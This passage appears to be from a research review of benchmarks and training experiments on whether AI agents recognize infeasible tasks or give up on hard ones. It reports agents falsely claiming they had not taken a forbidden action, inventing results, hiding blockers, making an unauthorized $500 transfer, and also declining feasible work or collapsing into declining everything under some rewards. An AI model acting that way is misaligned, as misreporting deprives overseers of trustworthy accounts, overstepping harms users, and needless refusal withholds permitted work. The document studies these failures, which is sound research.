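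GPT-5.5 might have wrongly given up on many feasible tasks. It was one of three models used to construct the infeasible set, and a task qualified only if all three had solved the original. On API-Bank, 184 of 209 tasks (88%) qualified, yet GPT-5.5 later solved only 45.9% of the originals. On τ-bench, 65% of the tasks qualified, and GPT-5.5 later solved 19.4% of the originals. The later evaluation may have used a stricter check of success. Or the message about feasibility may have made the model stop on tasks it could do, as the hint in WebArena's prompt did to GPT-4 in 2023, when it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

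The paper's appendix reports a joint score that credits an agent for solving a feasible task or stopping on an infeasible one. On τ-bench, an agent that always stopped would score 39.3%, more than any of the nine models, which scored between 10.7% and 37.1%. Averaged over all four datasets, always stopping would score about 37%, and every model did better.

The largest improvement came from splitting the work between two models, a planner that breaks the task into steps and an executor that carries them out. The paper reports that this cut the average false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%, but in its detailed results those are the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and with GPT-5.5 as its planner. The nine single models average 49.4%, and the eight planner and executor pairs average 11.9%. Qwen3.5-122B had a rate of 57.8% alone and 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B.

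A planner has to list what a task requires before the executor acts, so it plausibly notices when a tool is missing. But the team ran the planner-executor pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped almost every time would have produced the same results. For the pairs' joint scores, the team used the executor's success rate alone on feasible tasks, which assumes that the planner never wrongly stops one. The feasibility gate that Kumar and colleagues tested on OSWorld is better evidence that a separate check can work, since it caught most infeasible tasks without refusing any feasible ones.

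### Acting on one half of a pair and declining the other

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in AgentAbstain by scoring both tasks in each of 263 pairs. They tested 17 models once on each task. On average, the models correctly went ahead on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and correctly declined 59.1% of those where they should not. They therefore wrongly gave up on at most 19.4% of the first group. They declined about 40 percentage points more often when there was a reason to, whereas Wilcox and colleagues found a gap of 5 points for missing answers in questions about the Arctic.

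On average, models handled both tasks in a pair correctly 45.7% of the time. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did so for 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. Gemini went ahead on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and declined 65.4% of the tasks it should decline. Claude went ahead on 76.5% and declined 79.0%, and it was the only model that did better at declining than at acting.

The results within each pair help show whether agents decline tasks because they look difficult. The two halves share nearly everything, including how complicated the task looks, so an agent that declined daunting tasks would tend to decline both halves or neither, getting one right and the other wrong. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between success on the two halves, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it averaged −0.10 across the models. With these pass rates it could not have fallen much below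 −0.4, so the models may have a slight tendency to decline tasks that look difficult, but this explains little of what they did.

How well models declined depended heavily on the reason to decline. They did best when a tool was missing, getting both halves right in 67% of pairs. In these pairs, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined every infeasible half whose feasible half they had handled correctly. The two halves differ by a single tool, and the agent can see from its tool list that the tool is missing before it does anything. Giving up after some number of failed attempts can't easily explain this result, so it is good evidence that strong models can recognize this kind of infeasibility. However, each category has only 30 to 39 pairs.

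Contradictory requests were much harder. Models correctly went ahead with 90% of the consistent versions but declined only 41% of the contradictory ones. The hardest category was conflicting evidence, such as a file whose date disagrees with an official register. The average model handled both versions correctly in 28% of these pairs, and the failures were overwhelmingly cases where it went ahead when it should have declined.

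AgentAbstain's overall averages mix infeasibility with risk because some of its task pairs involve harm. The benchmark also checks whether the agent took the required actions but doesn't grade how well it did the whole job, and it doesn't rank the feasible tasks by difficulty. An agent could therefore habitually decline the hardest feasible tasks without these averages revealing it.

### From noticing a blocker to reporting it

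An agent may notice a blocker, the condition that makes a task infeasible, and still not report it. Chen and colleagues designed their scoring to locate where this happens. They adapted tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line jobs, and from the retail part of τ²-bench, in which the agent handles orders for a simulated customer. For each benchmark they made 96 infeasible tasks, which they call "blocked", and kept the feasible originals for comparison.

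The blocked tasks are of three types. In the first, something necessary is missing, such as when the customer wants to exchange an item that isn't in the order. In the second, the requirements conflict or are incomplete. The third type, which Chen and colleagues call traps, looks normal until the agent reads the records, which may show, for example, that the order belongs to a different customer.

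Each run on a blocked task goes through a ladder of checks:

| Step | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| M0 | Identify the true blocker somewhere in its run |
| M1 | Not invent a result or claim success |
| M2 | Formally decline, which on Terminal-Bench means writing a file called "infeasible.md" |
| M3 | Formally decline and give the correct reason |

Full credit requires all four, and the agent must have written the refusal itself, because the harness can also write the file. Chen and colleagues built a harness that produced a valid refusal on 53 of 64 blocked tasks, and the agent had written none of them.

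GPT-5.5 was the agent in the main experiments. When given only instructions on how to decline, it identified the blocker on 54 of 64 Terminal-Bench tasks (84.4%) and earned full credit on 26 (40.6%). On the other 28 tasks where it identified the blocker, it invented a result, skipped the formal refusal or gave a wrong reason. The 84.4% may somewhat overstate how often it understood the blocker, because a program checks this step by looking for cues in the run, and a passing remark might be enough.

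Because an agent can notice a blocker without reporting it, a low rate of declining doesn't prove a lack of recognition. A benchmark that checked only for the refusal file would have missed more than half of the cases in which GPT-5.5 had found the blocker, or would have misjudged why it failed. An agent that never sees the blocker needs better checks, while one that sees it and carries on needs a clearer way to report it or a stronger incentive to do so.

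Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures to decline, a tool had already returned the decisive information. Some agents may have overlooked it, but others clearly had not. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made an unauthorized $500 transfer. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

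In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which they should have declined, agents carried out the forbidden action but told the user that they hadn't. A grader who read only the final message would have counted these runs as correct refusals. In another 17.8%, the agent didn't act but never said why, so the user got no warning.

BLIND-ACT (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar behaviour in desktop agents. In its 90 tasks, built on OSWorld, the agent should notice something about the context, an ambiguity, or a contradictory or infeasible goal. Nine models pursued the goal regardless in 80.8% of cases on average. A language model judged the runs and agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time. Some of the agents that failed took actions that did not match their own reasoning, and others justified a step simply by the fact that the user had asked for it.

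MIRAGE-Bench tests fabrication more narrowly. It freezes a run when something is wrong, such as a missing button or a product that doesn't exist, and examines what the agent does next. Every model meets the same situation, so earlier mistakes can't explain the result, and the model has no failed tries of its own to count. But the situations in both benchmarks are meant to provoke a failure and have no feasible counterparts. An agent that stopped every time would look perfect, so neither benchmark can detect a habit of giving up on hard tasks.

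*What Benchmarks Don't Measure* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls the tendency to go ahead "compliance bias" and attributes it to training on human feedback and to benchmark scores, both of which favour going ahead. This fits the earlier analysis of scoring rules, since most benchmarks give no credit for refusing. However, none of the tests in this section varied the training reward, so they show the tendency but not its cause.

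In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex reduced the omissions substantially, which suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacle but didn't by default. The omission rate doesn't measure how often the same models give up on work that they could finish.

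### Tuning an agent to decline

Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could close the gap by changing the harness but not the model. An automatic search rewrote the prompts, control flow and stopping rules over eight rounds, trying three new versions per round and keeping whichever scored best. One search rewarded only full credit on blocked tasks, while a separate search also rewarded solving feasible ones.

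On the Terminal-Bench tasks used for the search, rewarding only declining raised full credit from 29 to 60 of 64 blocked tasks. That overstates the improvement. The search ran each version once per task and kept the best score, so it favoured lucky runs as well as good harnesses, and a rule that fits these 64 tasks may not fit others. The retail results on new tasks were much weaker:

| Harness (retail tasks not used in the search) | Blocked tasks with full credit | Feasible tasks solved | False give-ups |
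|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) | 0 of 32 |
| Tuned for declining alone | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 9 of 32 (28.1%) | 0 of 32 |
| Tuned for declining and solving | 10 of 32 (31.3%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) | 0 of 32 |

Tuning for declining alone didn't help on new blocked tasks and halved the number of feasible tasks solved. The agent formally declined none of the feasible tasks (last column), which contradicts the explanation that it had learned to give up on hard tasks. It failed ten more feasible tasks in some other way, perhaps by making wrong changes to an order or by stopping without a formal refusal.

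Each result comes from one run per task, and 32 tasks is a small sample. A score of 8 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 42%, so the two extra successes for the harness tuned on both goals may be luck. The loss of ten feasible solves is less likely to be due to chance. The two searches also started from different harnesses and evaluated different sets of tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

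Chen and colleagues separately asked the agent how likely each retail task was to be feasible. Before tuning, it gave the feasible task a higher probability than the blocked one in 63% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. With the harness tuned for declining alone, this rose to 86%, but the agent still earned full credit on only a quarter of the blocked tasks.

Asking the agent to reconsider helped on the retail search tasks but not on Terminal-Bench, so it is not a general remedy. With the harness tuned on both goals, one neutral request corrected 57.9% of the wrong feasibility judgments on the retail search tasks and overturned 2.5% of the right ones. It also made the agent wrongly give up on 12 of 347 feasible runs that it had first judged correctly. On Terminal-Bench, the request fixed none of the failed refusals, and about 13% of the tasks that the agent had declined no longer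 earned full credit.

Terminal-Bench provides the most direct evidence about hard tasks. Chen and colleagues ran each tuned harness three times on 45 feasible tasks that they had kept out of the search. The rates they report imply these counts:

| Harness | Solved | Failed without declining | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for declining alone | 75 of 135 | 54 | 6 |
| Tuned for declining and solving | 86 of 135 | 48 | 1 |

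With the harness tuned for declining alone, the agent declined 6 of 60 runs (10%), although the same harness had earned full credit on 60 of 64 blocked search tasks. An agent that declared every hard task infeasible would have declined most of the runs it couldn't solve, so this strongly suggests that the agent was reacting to signs of infeasibility and not just to difficulty. The tuning still seems to have made it slightly quicker to give up, but the difference of five runs is too small to be certain.

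Chen and colleagues didn't measure full credit for the tuned harnesses on new blocked Terminal-Bench tasks, so the comparison is incomplete. If the harness had mostly learned features of the 64 search tasks, the agent might decline few new tasks, whether blocked or solvable. Its low rate of false give-ups would then reflect a reluctance to decline anything.

Traps were the hardest type throughout. The agent didn't properly decline any of the 11 new traps under any of the three retail harnesses. On the search tasks, under a looser score that doesn't check the reason, the agent using the harness tuned for both goals got credit for 4 of 9 traps on Terminal-Bench and 5 of 21 in retail, compared with at least 65% of the blocked tasks whose problem was visible earlier. Liu and colleagues found no such difference between early and late signs overall and concluded that the kind of problem matters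 more than when it appears. Their late category of broken tools was fairly easy for the models, while Chen and colleagues' traps mostly involve conflicting records, which were hard in both studies.

### Which tests can answer the question

| Test | Runs agents on feasible versions | Reports false give-ups separately | Checks the stated reason | Ranks feasible tasks by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
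| FeasiGen, single models | Yes | No | No | No |
| FeasiGen, planner and executor | No | No | No | No |
| AgentAbstain | Yes | No, but they are at most 19% on average | Partly, through a judge | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

AgentAbstain and the study by Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the agents they tested recognize infeasibility rather than only difficulty. Strong models noticed a missing tool when its absence was visible in the tool list, and GPT-5.5 rarely declined Terminal-Bench tasks that it failed. FeasiGen's single-model results on its easier datasets also support this, but its planner results cannot, because nobody ran the planners on feasible tasks.

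The evidence is weakest for problems that an agent has to infer from a search that finds nothing, like the missing DXF command in the drawing program. Difficulty and infeasibility are easiest to confuse in these cases, but AgentAbstain and the Terminal-Bench and retail tasks do not focus on them.

A decisive test would pair feasible tasks that agents almost always fail with infeasible versions of the same tasks. Each feasible task would need a reference solution to show that it can be done, since agents rarely solve it. The test would then compare how often the agent declines each version, and check whether the reasons it gives for declining the infeasible one are true.

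Such a test would still describe only the agents tested. None of these studies trained a model on a known share of infeasible tasks, so an agent that mostly carries on may have had few of them in its training data. Experiments that vary this share are needed to show whether a larger one would teach agents to recognize infeasible tasks or to give up on hard ones.

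## Training experiments that vary the share of unanswerable tasks

A few research groups have varied the share of unanswerable questions in training while keeping the rest the same. Their results seem to conflict. The conflict is clearest between the two search agents of Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, one of which learned to decline about half of its questions and the other almost none.

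### Mathematics problems with something missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied whether models still decline unanswerable problems after reinforcement learning on solvable ones. They started with 40,307 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some to have no answer. It could delete a necessary condition, make a condition vague, add an unrealistic one, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself. For example, o3-mini changed a problem about the 1,000-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015 so that the subsets come from "some positive integers", which leaves no single answer. It could also leave a problem unchanged, because some edits are too easy to spot, such as setting a clock problem at 25:15.

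Two of the researchers checked 300 random rewrites. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's, which were often still solvable or obviously broken. The two agreed only moderately, which shows how hard it is to tell whether a competition problem can be solved. If the sample is representative, about 13% of the problems labeled unanswerable are flawed. These flawed problems would make up about 1.3% of a training set with 10% unanswerable problems, and some of them would reward the model for giving up on a solvable problem.

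Every problem ends with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer. A correct answer to a solvable problem earns 1 point, and so does "I don't know" on an unanswerable one. Any other response earns 0. Giving up on a solvable problem therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, which is the case *c* = 0 in the earlier derivation.

Shi and colleagues trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that after training on solvable problems alone, the models rarely declined to answer unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. The other three models ended at 1% or less. *BAPO* (2026) reports the same problem in search agents, which almost never admit that they don't know after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

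Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones reversed this in three of the four models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction training:

| Test | Trained on solvable problems only | Trained with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable competition problems: declined | 1% | 73% |
| Unanswerable word problems: declined | 1% | 81% |
| Unanswerable factual questions: declined | 1% | 94% |
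| GSM8K (school mathematics): correct | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (a wider range of mathematics): correct | 70% | 70% |
| Olympiad problems: correct | 25% | 23% |
| AMC23 (a 2023 competition): correct | 55% | 47% |

Scores fell most on AMC23, but that test has only 40 problems, so eight points is about three problems. All four models lost between 3 and 10 points on it.

### The full range of shares

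Shi and colleagues also tried shares of 1%, 30% and 50%. The figures below are approximate averages over the three unanswerable test sets and the five solvable ones.

| Model | Declines at 0–1% | Declines at 10% | Declines at 50% | Accuracy on solvable problems, 0% → 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 55% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | 50–53% throughout |
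| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25% | 75% | 98% | 36% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 95% | 49% → 43% |

Making 1% of the tasks unanswerable had almost no effect. Three of the models changed abruptly between 1% and 10%, and raising the share further mostly lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B reached the same 95% with a 30% share as with a 50% share.

When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to decline only 1% of the unanswerable competition problems and 4% of the unanswerable word problems. At 30%, it declined about 90% on average. The two instruction-trained models often reached their final rate of declining within 50 training steps, whereas Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150. This may be because a model that rarely says "I don't know" at the start rarely receives the reward for it. A 30% share gives such a model three times as many chances per step as a 10%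 share, which may be enough for it to learn before training ends.

### Did the models recognize unanswerable problems?

At a share of 50%, this reward favours declining everything if a model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of the unanswerable problems at that share but still solved 45% of the solvable ones, so it cannot have declined more than 55% of those and must have been responding to differences between the problems. The models probably weren't relying only on flaws in o3-mini's rewriting, because they also declined word problems from a separate dataset with human labels.

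The results are much less informative about hard problems, because Shi and colleagues did not report how often models gave up on solvable ones. When 10% of its training tasks were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23% of the Olympiad problems. It might have declined some or all of the other 77%, including many that it could sometimes have solved.

The 94% on factual questions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues regard it as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, since the training contained only mathematics. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that had learned to decline everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%.

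The models may also depend on an instruction that invites them to say "I don't know". *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with such an instruction in half of its prompts. Without the instruction in any test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did count false give-ups. They used the same mathematics data to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first studied about 4,600 worked examples, some of which ended in a decline, and then went through reinforcement learning with about 30% unanswerable questions. Their reward deducted a point for a false give-up and paid extra for correctly stating what was missing. They also trained versions without some of these ingredients:

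| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No unanswerable training data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No worked examples | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The untrained model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. After full training, it declined unanswerable questions 48 percentage points more often than answerable ones, so it did learn to tell them apart. But it also declined a fifth of the answerable questions, about 20 points more than the version trained without unanswerable data, and it got about 10 points fewer of them right. So it would otherwise have solved roughly half of the additional questions it declined.

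The worked examples hardly affected how often the model declined unanswerable questions, perhaps because it already declined some before training and reinforcement learning could strengthen that behavior. But they greatly improved its explanations for declining. Without them, the model could correctly explain only about one decline in eight.

### A search agent with two starting points

Zhang and colleagues varied the share for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over as many as 20 turns. They used two starting points. In the "from scratch" runs, reinforcement learning began directly from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the warm-start runs, the same model first studied 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. They then tested each agent on questions from three ordinary question sets:

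| Share of unanswerable training questions | From scratch: declined | From scratch: correct | Warm start: declined | Warm start: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

The test questions have answers, so nearly every decline in this table is a false give-up, except where the agent's copy of Wikipedia lacked the necessary facts. The experiment therefore shows how a larger share of unanswerable training tasks makes an agent give up on ordinary questions, but not whether the agent got better at recognizing unanswerable ones.

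The from-scratch agent gave up most on the hardest questions:

| Test set | Correct with no unanswerable training questions | Declined at 10% share | Declined at 20% share | Declined at 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.0% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 36.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.1% | 4.4% | 22.2% | 44.9% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 9.6% | 47.1% | 75.1% |

This is close to what the earlier derivation predicts for an agent that can't tell whether a question is answerable. Such an agent should decline when its chance of success is below 11% if 10% of the questions are unanswerable, below 25% if 20% are, and below 43% if 30% are. The agent's average success rate is well below 43% on MuSiQue, where it declined three quarters of the questions, and above 43% on HotpotQA, where it declined about a third.

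The agent could have answered many of these declined questions correctly. When the share of unanswerable training tasks rose from 0% to 30%, it declined 52 percentage points more of the questions and answered 17 points fewer correctly. If its ability was otherwise unchanged, it would have got about a third of the newly declined questions right. It did tend to decline harder questions, since its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 47% to 59%.

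### Does a warm-started agent never try declining?

The warm start trained the agent only on successful searches, and after that stage the agent declined none of the test questions. An obvious explanation for its later behaviour is that it never declined during training and so never received the reward for declining.

This isn't literally true, because Zhang and colleagues also trained the warm-started agent with a fixed reward for every decline, and it ended up declining 24% to 44% of the questions. It must have declined occasionally in training, or the reward would have had no effect.

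The agent may still have declined too rarely to learn from unanswerable questions. It attempted each question 16 times, and an unanswerable question can teach it to decline only if it declines in at least one attempt. The table below gives the expected number of unanswerable questions with at least one decline in one pass through 5,000 training questions, assuming that the agent is equally likely to decline each unanswerable question.

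| Chance that an attempt is a decline | 10% unanswerable | 30% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 24 |
| 1% | 74 | 223 |
| 10% | 407 | 1,222 |

Tripling the share of unanswerable tasks at most triples the number of useful questions. The agent's initial tendency to decline can matter far more, since one agent may decline a thousand times as often as another.

Training on answerable questions that a warm-started agent sometimes solves also discourages it from declining. Most answerable questions were of this kind because Zhang and colleagues had removed questions that the agent always or never solved in a trial run. A fixed reward for declining weakens this effect because the agent also receives it for declining answerable questions.

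The agent also had little time to learn, since five passes through the data at 256 questions per update came to about 100 updates. The warm-started agent declined to answer 1.8% of the time when 30% of the questions were unanswerable, compared with 0.4% when 20% were. It may have been starting to learn, and longer training might have raised the rate much further, but testing that would need another experiment.

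### Declines in the worked examples

Developers can also teach an agent to decline by example. Zhang and colleagues made 10%, 20% or 30% of the worked examples end in a decline, without any reinforcement learning. The agent then declined 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions, so the rate was about the same at 30% as at 10%. The agent also didn't decline harder questions more often. It declined 23% to 27% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 5% to 7% of those in MuSiQue, the hardest set. It may have learned to decline in the kinds of situation where the stronger model had declined in the examples, whereas reinforcement learning from scratch had made it give up according to its own chance of success.

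Example answers that abstain help only if they are paired with questions the model should not answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) replaced a random 30% of example answers with an abstention before reinforcement learning. Accuracy dropped significantly for both models tested, on medical questions and on mathematics. The paper suggests that a share of 10% to 20% might work better. But random abstentions contain no information about when to abstain, so a smaller share would probably reduce the damage without teaching the model which questions to leave unanswered.

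Filtering training data may unintentionally make a model worse at declining to call a tool when none fits the request. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026), a small model that calls tools in Tajik, was trained only on conversations with at least one tool call, so its training data had no examples in which tools were available but none fitted the request. In one data source, the filter removed 15,144 of 78,362 conversations. After training, the model's rate of correctly declining to call a tool in English fell from 62.1% to 31.0%. The developers think the filter is the likely cause but have not retrained the model to check.

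*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports the opposite effect. About 780 sampled runs from a public dataset contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and training on this data made a model with 4 billion parameters less likely to call tools in general. Another version was trained on cleaned data plus examples where the model rightly declined because a tool was missing. Learning to decline for this reason did not carry over to irrelevant requests. The model declined 180 of 240 such requests, the same number as a version trained on the clean data alone. On a second set of 884, it declined 586, while the version trained on the clean data alone declined 656.

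### Infeasible desktop tasks

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained desktop agents on tasks that GPT-4o wrote from screenshots, including some infeasible tasks that the agent had to end with FAIL. Another model judged each attempt four times from screenshots, and the agent earned the reward only if all four verdicts were that it had succeeded.

The agent made 64 attempts at each task, and training discarded every task on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. Groups this large make an infeasible task more likely to survive the filter. An agent that chooses FAIL in 1% of its attempts will do so at least once in 47% of groups of 64, compared with 15% of groups of 16.

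Yang and colleagues tested two agents on OSWorld, with and without its 30 infeasible tasks. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Agent | All 369 tasks | 339 feasible tasks | 30 infeasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS before training | 17.7% | 11.3% | about 90% |
| UI-TARS after training | 20.2% | 15.8% | about 70% |
| Aguvis before training | 3.0% | 2.4% | about 10% |
| Aguvis after training | 4.9% | 4.5% | about 9% |

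Before training, UI-TARS earned about 40% of its score by choosing FAIL on infeasible tasks. It solved only 11% of feasible tasks but correctly declined 90% of infeasible ones, so it may have been choosing FAIL whenever it got stuck. After training, it solved about 15 more feasible tasks but correctly declined about six fewer infeasible ones. Its success rate on feasible tasks therefore rose by 4.5 points, but its overall score rose by only 2.5.

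Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge knew too little about particular programs to recognize infeasible tasks, and that its mistaken rewards made the agent overconfident. The drop could also be partly an improvement if the agent had previously been choosing FAIL out of habit, but checking this would require a count of how often it gave up on feasible tasks, which the scores don't provide.

They also trained a version without infeasible tasks and compared the two on three everyday applications: a browser, an email program and a video player. The agent trained with infeasible tasks got 41.3% of infeasible test tasks right, compared with 22.1% for the one trained without them. On feasible tasks, the two succeeded 25.4% and 24.2% of the time. The infeasible tasks seem to have helped without making the agent give up more on feasible ones. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the experiment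 only compares some infeasible tasks with none and the test covers only part of OSWorld's 30 infeasible tasks.

### Why the same share gives opposite results

Much of the difference between the two search agents comes from how they behaved before reinforcement learning. That can't explain why the from-scratch search agent did so much worse than the mathematics models, because Shi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on mathematics stayed between 50% and 53% at every share of unanswerable tasks up to 50%, but its accuracy as a search agent fell from 47% to 31% when 30% of the tasks were unanswerable.

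The most likely reason is that unanswerable mathematics problems are easier to recognize. The model can find that a condition is missing by working through the text of the problem. A search agent, like the agent looking for a DXF command in the drawing program, knows only that it has found nothing so far, which also happens with hard questions that do have answers. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two studies also used different training algorithms and numbers of updates.

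*Omni-Persona* (2026) tests whether a model can match a face, a voice or a description to one of four stored people and then answer a question about that person. In the unanswerable version, the right person is missing and the distractors are deliberately similar in looks or voice. As the unanswerable share of training tasks rose from zero to about half, the model's rate of correct declines rose from 0.6% to 63.0%, but its rate of correct answers fell from 43.0% to 24.3%, below the 34.0% it had before training. The mathematics models declined more and lost less accuracy.

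These results suggest that the effect of the share of unanswerable tasks depends on the agent. If an agent can recognize unanswerable tasks, the share only needs to be large enough for it to discover that declining is sometimes rewarded, and 10% was enough for three of the four mathematics models. If it can't recognize them, a larger share makes it give up on easier and easier tasks. If it almost never declines to begin with, even a share of 30% may change very little.

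Before choosing a share, a developer could therefore measure how often the agent already declines. Huang and colleagues found large differences between phone and desktop agents. AgentCPM-GUI correctly stopped on 0.24% of instructions that contradicted themselves, while Qwen3-VL-4B stopped on 9.85%. If each agent's rate were the same for every such instruction, about 4% of AgentCPM-GUI's groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one correct stop, compared with 81% of Qwen3-VL-4B's. Telling the agents to check feasibility first raised Qwen3-VL-4B's rate to 34.55% and lowered its success on feasible instructions by 1.6 points, so such a prompt could produce the declines that training needs. But it raised AgentCPM-GUI's rate only to 0.85%, and an agent that learns to decline under a prompt may not decline without it.

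Pairing tasks may allow a high share of infeasible tasks without encouraging the agent to give up. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) put each request in two environments, one where the task was feasible and one where it wasn't. Half of the tasks were therefore infeasible, but the wording of the request gave no hint as to which. They repeatedly revised an agent's harness and accepted a revision only if it reduced neither the rate of correct declines nor the rate of getting both halves of a pair right. On 60 new pairs, correct declines rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, and success on feasible tasks rose from 68.3% to 76.7%. They didn't change the model, so whether reinforcement learning on such pairs would work as well is an open question.

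## Rewards for declining a task

The reward for declining also affects when an agent gives up. A plain outcome reward gives nothing for declining, and search agents trained with it largely stop doing so, as the mathematics models in the previous section did. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports this for Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use a search engine through Search-R1, a training method that rewards only correct answers. On questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, the model's rate of declining fell from 47% before training to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

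*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool refused to return results for unanswerable questions. Three models then declined 83.7% of these questions on average. A Search-R1 agent declined fewer than 1% and answered 94% wrongly. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, so a reward that gives no credit for declining is probably not the only cause of such low rates.

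### A fixed reward for every decline

The simplest remedy is a fixed reward *r* for any decline. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is Chow's problem again, and declining pays when *r* is larger than the solve rate *p*. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of *r* on the search agent from the previous section:

| Reward for declining | From scratch: declined | From scratch: correct | Warm start: declined | Warm start: correct | Warm start: correct when it answered |
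|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 0.2 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 | not tested | not tested | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| 0.6 | not tested | not tested | 42.1% | 43.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.8 | not tested | not tested | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |

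An ideal agent would barely react to a reward of 0.05 for declining, because it would decline only questions that it solves less than 5% of the time. But the from-scratch agent declined everything. A likely reason is how group-relative training turns rewards into advantages. The agent made 16 attempts at each question. If one attempt declines and the other 15 fail, the decline gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, whether it earns 0.05 or 0.8, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward.

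The push away from declining is much weaker. If the agent declines in one attempt, succeeds in one and fails in 14, a decline that earns 0.05 gets an advantage of only −0.06. Even if half of the attempts succeed, the advantage is only −0.9. It therefore takes about four questions that the agent solves half the time to offset the encouragement to decline from one question on which all the other attempts fail. If declining earns exactly zero, all rewards for that one question are equal and it has no effect, which would explain the sudden change between 0 and 0.05. Training also rewarded good citations, which this calculation leaves out. Once the agent declines every time, all rewards in a group are equal, so it can't learn to attempt questions again.

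The warm-started agent didn't collapse, probably because it solved more questions and rarely declined at first. With a larger reward for declining, it declined more often and the answers it gave were more reliable, but it answered fewer questions correctly.

### A reward that depends on the question

AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives a larger reward for declining questions that the agent usually fails. It works in four steps:

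1. Run a version of the agent that never earned anything for declining on each training question, and estimate its solve rate *p*.
2. Raise any estimate below 0.05 to 0.05.
3. Set the base reward for declining to 1 − *p*^*g*, where *g* is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses.
4. During training, lower this reward if the agent declines more often than expected and raise it if the agent declines less often.

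A smaller *g* makes declining less attractive, so the paper calls it the "courage" factor. The base rewards for two values of *g* are:

| Estimated solve rate | Reward for declining, *g* = 1 | Reward for declining, *g* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
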